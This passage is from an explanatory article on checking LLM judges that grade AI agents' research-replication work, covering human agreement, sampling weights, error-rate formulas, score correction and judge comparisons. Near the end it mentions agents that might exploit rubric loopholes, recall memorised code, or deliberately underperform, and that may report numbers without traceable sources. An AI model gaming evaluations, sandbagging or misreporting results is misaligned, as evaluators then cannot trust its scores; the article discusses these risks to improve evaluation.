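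Bedi and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 60 of these requirements, taken from the work of Claude Opus 4.6. The verdicts matched on 56 of the 60 (93.3%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 97%.

The share of met requirements matters here too. GPT-5.4 met 82.8% of requirements, the largest share of any agent in the benchmark. If Opus 4.6 met a similar share of the 60 sampled requirements, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the human about 50 times, and the real judge's kappa would be around 0.77, which is good but less impressive than the 93.3% agreement suggests. The benchmark's more useful lesson may be that more than two-thirds of its requirements don't need a judge, so the judge's errors can't affect them.

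The Odysseys study of web tasks falls between these two results, with a kappa of 0.788 over 120 trajectories when each requirement was judged separately. Kappas between about 0.8 and 0.9 therefore seem achievable with 2026 models when the requirements are narrow and the judge can see the evidence. None of these studies covers large research codebases, where the 2025 judges had the most trouble.

Some agreement figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues also had two experts rate the quality of the tasks and requirements from 1 to 5, and report that 95.9% of paired ratings differed by no more than one point. The average ratings were about 4.5, so most must have been 4 or 5, and any two such ratings are within one point. Experts who chose between 4 and 5 at random would also score highly on this measure.

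Verdicts with more than two levels need a measure that accounts for the size of a disagreement. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied which values agents favour when two conflict, such as loyalty and fairness. Their judge scores each requirement 0, 1 or 2, using a description of the behaviour that earns each score. A plain alignment rate counts a judge's 0 against a human's 2 the same as a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa, a variant of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, would suit such a scale better.

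Dong and colleagues also had psychologists proofread every rubric and rewrite unsound items. Such a review can establish that the requirements make sense, but to learn whether the judge applies them as an expert would, researchers must compare the judge's verdicts with an expert's.

### Validating a judge for a new tree

A team that writes its own tree needs to measure agreement itself rather than rely on a published figure, because agreement depends on the requirements, the agents and the judge model. The procedure below draws on what worked in the studies above and what they lacked.

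**The team should choose submissions first, then leaves within each one.** The sample should cover every agent the team plans to compare and include both weak and strong work. It should exclude submissions that the team used to develop the judge's prompt or tools. Leaves from one submission share the same files, so a single misreading can affect many verdicts. Five leaves from each of 20 submissions are therefore more informative than 100 leaves from one.

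**Sample both verdicts and every type of leaf.** If the agent met few requirements, a random sample will contain too few "met" verdicts to estimate precision. The team can sample equal numbers of both verdicts instead, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a judge has graded 1,000 leaves, and people check 100 of each verdict:

| Judge's verdict | Leaves in the run | Leaves checked | Human agrees |
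|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 200 | 100 | 85 |
| Not met | 800 | 100 | 95 |

Without weighting, the sample gives an alignment rate of 90% and a recall of 85/90, or 94%. But each checked leaf that the judge marked "not met" represents eight leaves in the run, while each one it marked "met" represents two. In the full run, the judge would have correctly passed about 170 leaves, correctly failed 760 and wrongly failed 40. The alignment rate is therefore 93%, but recall is 170/210, or 81%, which means the judge misses almost one in five met leaves.

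**Two people should grade every sampled leaf independently.** They should have the same evidence as the judge but not see its verdicts. They should get written instructions beforehand on whether to run the code, how to treat placeholder data, and what to do when an earlier requirement has failed, because the DevAI graders differed on these points. At least one grader should be someone who didn't write the tree.

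The team should measure how well the human graders agree with each other before they discuss their verdicts, because that agreement shows what a language-model judge can reasonably achieve. If two experts have a kappa of 0.75, a judge with a kappa of 0.73 against each of them is about as good as a third expert. If the experts reach 0.95, the same judge is clearly worse. The team should keep these first verdicts, because a later consensus doesn't show how much the graders disagreed.

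Resolving each disagreement and recording its cause shows whether the tree needs to change. A grader may have overlooked a file, the human and the judge may have seen different evidence, or the requirement may be ambiguous. Only an ambiguous requirement calls for a change to the tree. Caldwell and colleagues found that more specific wording fixed several of their judge's errors, but measuring agreement again on the same submissions would overstate it, because the team wrote the new wording after seeing those errors. Agreement under the revised tree should be measured on new submissions.

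**It helps to report results separately for each type of leaf and each agent.** The four counts from the first table in this section are enough, because a reader can use them to calculate every measure, as well as the score a judge would get by always giving the same verdict. A breakdown by agent shows whether the judge is more lenient toward one of them, as the DevAI judge was toward GPT-Pilot. Leaves that act as gates should have a separate sample, since the average agreement on ordinary leaves may not reflect agreement on gates.

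For a type of leaf with 90% agreement, checking 100 leaves gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and checking 400 gives about 3. These margins assume that the leaves are independent, which they are not, so the real margins are wider. Li and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole tasks. They drew 50 tasks at random from their sample of 50, allowing repeats, and calculated kappa. They did this 2,000 times to see how much kappa varied. The same method works with submissions.

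With three types of leaf, as in PaperBench, grading 100 of each means 300 leaves and 600 human verdicts, two per leaf. That takes about 10 hours at the DevAI graders' pace of a minute per verdict, or 150 hours at PaperBench's limit of 15 minutes. Grading research code will probably take well over 10 hours and well under 150. The team has to repeat at least part of this work whenever it changes the judge model or starts grading a very different kind of agent, so it makes sense to keep the labelled submissions and run each new judge on them first.

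## How wrong verdicts change the score, and how to read a reported one

A judge's overall score can be almost exactly right even when many of its verdicts are wrong. In the DevAI study, people found that OpenHands met 42.89% of the requirements. The plain language-model judge, given both the files and the trajectory, put the figure at 43.16%, yet 29% of its verdicts differed from the human ones.

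### Errors that cancel out

The percentages that Zhuge and colleagues published are enough to work out roughly how many errors of each kind the judges made on OpenHands:

| Judge | Unmet requirements passed | Met requirements failed | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, files only | 15 | 130 | 11.5% |
| Plain judge, files and trajectory | 54 | 53 | 43.2% |
| Agent judge, files only | 17 | 18 | 42.6% |

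When the plain judge had the trajectory, it wrongly passed about as many requirements as it wrongly failed, so the errors cancelled out in the score. When it had only the files, nearly all its errors were wrongly failed requirements, and the score was more than 31 points too low. The agent judge made a third as many errors as the plain judge did with the trajectory. But both scores were 0.27 points away from the human score, so the two judges would look equally good to anyone who compared only the scores.

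The errors also cancelled out for only one agent. The plain judge with the trajectory scored MetaGPT 6.6 points too high and GPT-Pilot 6.0 points too low. It therefore scored OpenHands above GPT-Pilot, 43.2% to 38.8%, although people rated GPT-Pilot slightly better. The agent judge with the trajectory was within two points of the human score for all three agents and ranked them correctly.

Wrong verdicts that cancel out in a simple count may not cancel out under a stricter scoring rule. On OpenHands, the plain judge with the trajectory passed every requirement in four tasks, while human evaluators did so in only one. When prerequisites counted, the judge's score was 32.2%, compared with 28.7% from the human evaluators. Its verdicts were wrong for almost three requirements in ten, which would have misled a developer who used them to decide what to fix.

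### How errors shift an average

Two rates describe a judge's errors. Let t be the chance that it passes a leaf the agent met, and f the chance that it passes a leaf the agent didn't meet. If the true score is s, the met leaves hold a share s of the weight and contribute t × s to the observed score on average. The unmet leaves hold the remaining 1 − s and contribute f × (1 − s). Adding these gives

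observed score = f + (t − f) × s

Suppose that t is 0.85 and f is 0.10:

| True score | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 85% |

This judge scores weak work too high and strong work too low. The errors cancel when the true score is f/(1 − t + f), which is 40% here. For the plain judge with the trajectory on OpenHands, t was about 66% and f about 26%, so the errors cancelled at 43%, which happened to be almost exactly the agent's true score.

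The measured gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by t − f. In the example, a true gap of 70 points becomes 52.5 points. The order of the agents stays the same as long as t and f are the same for both, but the DevAI results show that t and f may differ between agents.

The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates don't depend on a leaf's weight. If the judge makes more mistakes on heavy leaves than on light ones, t and f measured over all leaves will give the wrong correction. It is then better to measure t and f separately for each type of leaf, apply the formula to each type, and combine the results using the weights.

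The rates can also change with the quality of the work. In PaperBench, an agent built on o3-mini scored 2.6%. The observed score can't be lower than f unless the judge passes unmet leaves more often than met ones, so f was at most 2.6% on those submissions. But a judge can easily recognize that a leaf is unmet when the agent wrote no code for it. A large repository of plausible but incorrect code gives the judge many more chances to pass something by mistake, so a rate measured on weak submissions may be too low for strong ones.

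### Correcting a score

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true score:

true score = (observed score − f) / (t − f)

With the same rates, an observed score of 25% is corrected to (0.25 − 0.10)/0.75, or 20%. Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of t and f, which have to come from leaves that people have checked. An observed 25% corresponds to a true score of 25% if f is 0.05, and 14% if f is 0.15. For high scores, t matters more. An observed 77.5% corresponds to a true score of 96% if t is 0.80, and 84% if t is 0.90. A corrected score below 0% or above 100% usually means that the rates came from a different kind of submission. Because t and f are uncertain, it makes sense to publish the corrected score as a range, next to the uncorrected one.

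This uncertainty can matter a lot in PaperBench, because its judge is weakest on code leaves, which carry most of the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 35.4% of the code requirements by weight. If code leaves make up 57% to 59% of the total weight, as estimated earlier, they account for at least 20 of the agent's 21.0 points.

Two hypothetical judges could give the same code score, 35.4%, to work of very different quality. If a judge passes 90% of the met code leaves (t) and 20% of the unmet ones (f), the true code score is 22% and the total falls from 21.0% to about 13%. If it passes 70% and 5%, the true code score is 47% and the total rises to about 28%. On an even mix of met and unmet leaves, both judges would have a higher F1 than the 0.72 that o3-mini scored on code, so F1 can't show whether 21.0% is too high or too low. Readers would need t and f for each type of leaf to work that out.

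### Random noise and shared mistakes

The formula gives the average result over many gradings, and any single grading will differ from it by chance. Suppose each verdict has a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The standard deviation of one verdict is then √(0.15 × 0.85), or about 0.36. For the average of 200 equally weighted leaves, it is 0.36/√200, or about 2.5 percentage points.

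Unequal weights increase the noise. If e is the error rate and w₁ to wₙ are the effective weights, the standard deviation of the score is

√(e × (1 − e) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights gives the number of equally weighted leaves that would produce the same noise. Suppose ten of the 200 leaves have effective weights of 7% each and the other 190 share the remaining 30%. The tree is then as noisy as one with 20 equally weighted leaves, and the standard deviation rises to 8 points. The small tree from the section on weights has 12 leaves but is as noisy as one with six equally weighted leaves, with a standard deviation of about 14 points.

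This kind of noise matters most for a single task. PaperBench's main results average the scores of 60 submissions per agent, three for each of the 20 papers. If independent errors caused 8 points of noise in each submission's score, the average would have only about one point of noise.

Mistakes that affect many verdicts in the same direction don't average out like this. If the judge never sees the evaluation script, it may fail all 20 leaves about the evaluation, and a tree with 200 equal leaves loses up to 10 points at once. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between every pair of verdicts raises the standard deviation for 200 equal leaves from 2.5 points to 11.5, and adding more leaves can't bring it below 11.3. Averaging over more papers helps if the mistakes are specific to each paper, but not if the judge is too lenient everywhere.

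The agent's work also varies between attempts. On one paper about adapting image models with masks, o1 scored 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8% in three runs. A spread that wide probably comes mostly from the agent, and Starace and colleagues recommend several runs per paper for this reason. They report a score of 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of 0.8 points. That error reflects variation between runs, including any random noise from the judge, but not a consistent bias in the judge or the effect of choosing a different set of 20 papers.

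### Grading the same work again

Repeated grading is the easiest way to measure the random part of a judge's error. For *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of follow-up papers, Lee and colleagues had two judges grade the same 52 submissions four times each. The judges were GPT-6-Astra in OpenAI's Codex software and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The table shows how often all four gradings agreed.

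| | GPT-6-Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual leaves about the research | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Individual leaves about integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Whether the submission passed on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Overall grade of the submission | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude's verdicts were steadier than GPT-6-Astra's on individual leaves but much less steady on whole submissions. This can happen because a submission must pass every integrity leaf, so one changed verdict can let it pass if it was failing only one leaf, but not if it was failing ten. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude's verdicts varied more often on leaves that decided the outcome, while GPT-6-Astra's varied more often on submissions that were failing anyway.

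A strict judge can therefore look very consistent. None of GPT-6-Astra's four gradings passed any submission on both integrity and completeness, so they agreed on that combined verdict for every submission, just as they would have if the judge had failed everything without reading it.

Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6-Astra as their official judge because their main results depend on whole submissions. A team that reports a weighted average might reasonably have preferred Claude, whose individual verdicts were more stable. Either team would still have to check its judge against people, because a judge can make the same mistake four times.

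Repeating an identical prompt can also fail to show that a verdict depends on the prompt's wording. Pan, Yang and colleagues (*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, 2026) put each requirement to the judge in six differently worded prompts with the same meaning. If all six verdicts agree, the judge is probably confident, and if they split three to three, it is close to guessing. They use about 2,000 requirements with reference verdicts to convert the level of agreement into a weight, so that verdicts with less agreement count for less.

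The researchers tested the method on pairs of written answers, where one doubtful verdict can reverse a close comparison. The method would be less suitable for a requirement tree, because an essential requirement doesn't become less important when it is hard to judge. For agent work, the six prompts would be more useful for finding doubtful leaves that a person should check, though they can't reveal a mistake the judge makes under every wording.

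### Changing the judge

Switching judges can change the results much more than grading again with the same judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 submissions from *Into the Unknown* with the official prompt and rubric. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6-Astra, had passed six. The two judges disagreed on eight submissions. Claude passed seven of these and GPT-6-Astra passed the other.

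The judges differed much less on individual leaves. On average, the share of integrity leaves that Claude failed in each submission was only 5.4 percentage points lower, but because every leaf had to pass, this doubled the number of passes. The table shows the share of integrity leaves that each judge failed.

| Agents built on models from | Submissions | GPT-6-Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
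|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put the three groups in the same order and ranked the individual agents similarly. Changing the judge therefore affected the comparison between agents less than it affected the pass rate. This matches the formula for bias, in which changing t and f moves every score but preserves the order if t and f are similar for all agents.

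Claude was especially lenient toward agents built on Anthropic's own models, but this is weak evidence of favouritism. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and the judges used different software with different access to files, so the leniency may not come from the model itself. Claude graded most of the submissions only once. Nobody checked the disagreements by hand, so we can't tell which judge was closer to the truth.

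Nor do the results mean that Claude models are lenient in general, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 was stricter than the human graders on SkillForgeBench.

### Faults that no leaf covers

Even a perfect judge can grade only the leaves it is given. To test what their rubrics left out, Lee and colleagues sent the original papers' authors three anonymous follow-ups each, written by different agents. The team then compared the authors' criticisms with the rubrics and the judge's verdicts.

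The rubrics covered all 41 criticisms about whether a follow-up had achieved its goal, and the judge agreed with every one. A judge that failed every leaf would also have agreed with them all, so this is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. Of the 133 weaknesses the authors said they would raise as reviewers, the rubrics covered 125, and the judge agreed on 104 of those. For scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered 55 of 73 criticisms, and the judge agreed on 35. One author complained, for example, that the papers didn't tell a story, which no leaf addressed.

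A leaf can also check only a small part of its subject. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that searches an agent's result files for the source of each number in its paper. It found a source for 63% of the numbers in GPT-5.6-Sol's papers but only 14% of those in Claude Opus 5.5's. Yet the official judge had given the two models' papers nearly the same average integrity scores, 92% and 93%.

A likely reason, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that the rubrics have only two or three leaves per submission about tracing numbers, so the judge checks a few prominent results and ignores the rest. A high integrity score may therefore be little evidence about the numbers that no leaf covers. The program misses about two-thirds of the numbers that do have a proper source, so 14% doesn't mean that the other 86% are wrong.

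### Comparing PaperBench scores from 2025 and 2026

In 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba reported a PaperBench score of 93.0% for its open-weight model Qwen3.8, according to the news site Forkast. This score is not directly comparable to the 21.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in 2025. Alibaba reportedly used PaperBench Code-Dev, the variant that grades only code, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, while the 21.0% is for the full benchmark, with o3-mini as the judge.

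A fairer baseline for the 93.0% is the 43.4% that o1 scored on Code-Dev in 2025. The same agent scored 24.4% on the full benchmark, so the choice of variant alone accounts for 19 points. Much of the rise on Code-Dev is probably real, since coding agents have improved a lot since then, but different judges produced the two scores.

By the formula for bias, the observed score can't be higher than t, the share of met leaves that the judge passes, unless the judge passes unmet leaves more often than met ones. A score of 93.0% therefore implies that Opus 4.6 passes at least 93% of met leaves. If o3-mini passes only 85% of them, it could score the same submissions no higher than 85%. Running Opus 4.6 on JudgeEval, where people have already graded every leaf, would show how much of its high pass rate is justified.

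The agents' working conditions also affect the score. Tripling the 12-hour limit that was standard in 2025 raised o1's score on the full benchmark only from 24.4% to 26.0%, and o1 made most of its progress in the first hour. A newer agent that keeps working productively may gain far more from extra time. The software around the model can affect the score even more. When Starace and colleagues changed it to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 use all their time and work in small steps, o1 went from about eight points behind Claude to about eight points ahead.

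It would also be a mistake to convert a Code-Dev score into a full one, since the two correlated only weakly for o1 (0.48). Starace and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 percentage points

For a Code-Dev score of 93.0%, the line gives a full-benchmark score of 47%, which is too low if code holds 55% to 60% of the weight. With those weights, an agent that meets 93% of the code leaves should score just over 50% even if nothing runs, and could score up to about 96% if its code runs and reproduces the results. The line describes an agent from 2025 that rarely got its experiments to work, and it doesn't extend to a much stronger one.

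A person should also read some of the highest-scoring submissions to find out whether the agent did the work, recalled the original code or exploited a loophole. Most of the papers' original code is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned it in training. They also couldn't rule out loopholes in trees with so many requirements, or an agent that deliberately does worse than it can. They didn't expect even the original authors' repositories to score 100%, because these are often incomplete or contain bugs.

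GPT-6-Astra's 59% on *PAPERBENCHX* doesn't provide a direct comparison either, because that benchmark uses different papers despite its name.

### What a report should state

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that benchmarks name the judge behind every pass rate and, where possible, add a second judge from another company or an automatic check. Readers also need several other details to interpret a score:

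- **The benchmark and the agent:** the exact variant, the number of tasks and attempts, the model and the software around it, the time limit, the hardware and the rules on internet access.
- **The judge:** the exact model, its prompt and tools, the evidence it received, how often it graded each submission, and how the team combined repeated verdicts.
- **The judge's errors:** t and f for each type of leaf, with the number of leaves that people checked and the agents that produced them.
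- **The scoring rule:** the weights, prerequisites and gates, with a score for each branch and the share of tasks completed in full.
- **The uncertainty:** the variation between attempts, the variation between gradings of the same attempt, and the range of corrected scores. A single margin of error hides which of these is largest.
- **The verdicts:** the judge's decision on every leaf, preferably with the submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could re-examine *Into the Unknown* only because Lee and colleagues had released all 540 gradings and the agents' files.

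When a team replaces its judge, it should regrade some of the old submissions with the new judge. For example, if Opus 4.6 graded o1's Code-Dev submissions from 2025, the result could be compared with Qwen3.8's 93.0% because the same judge would have graded both.
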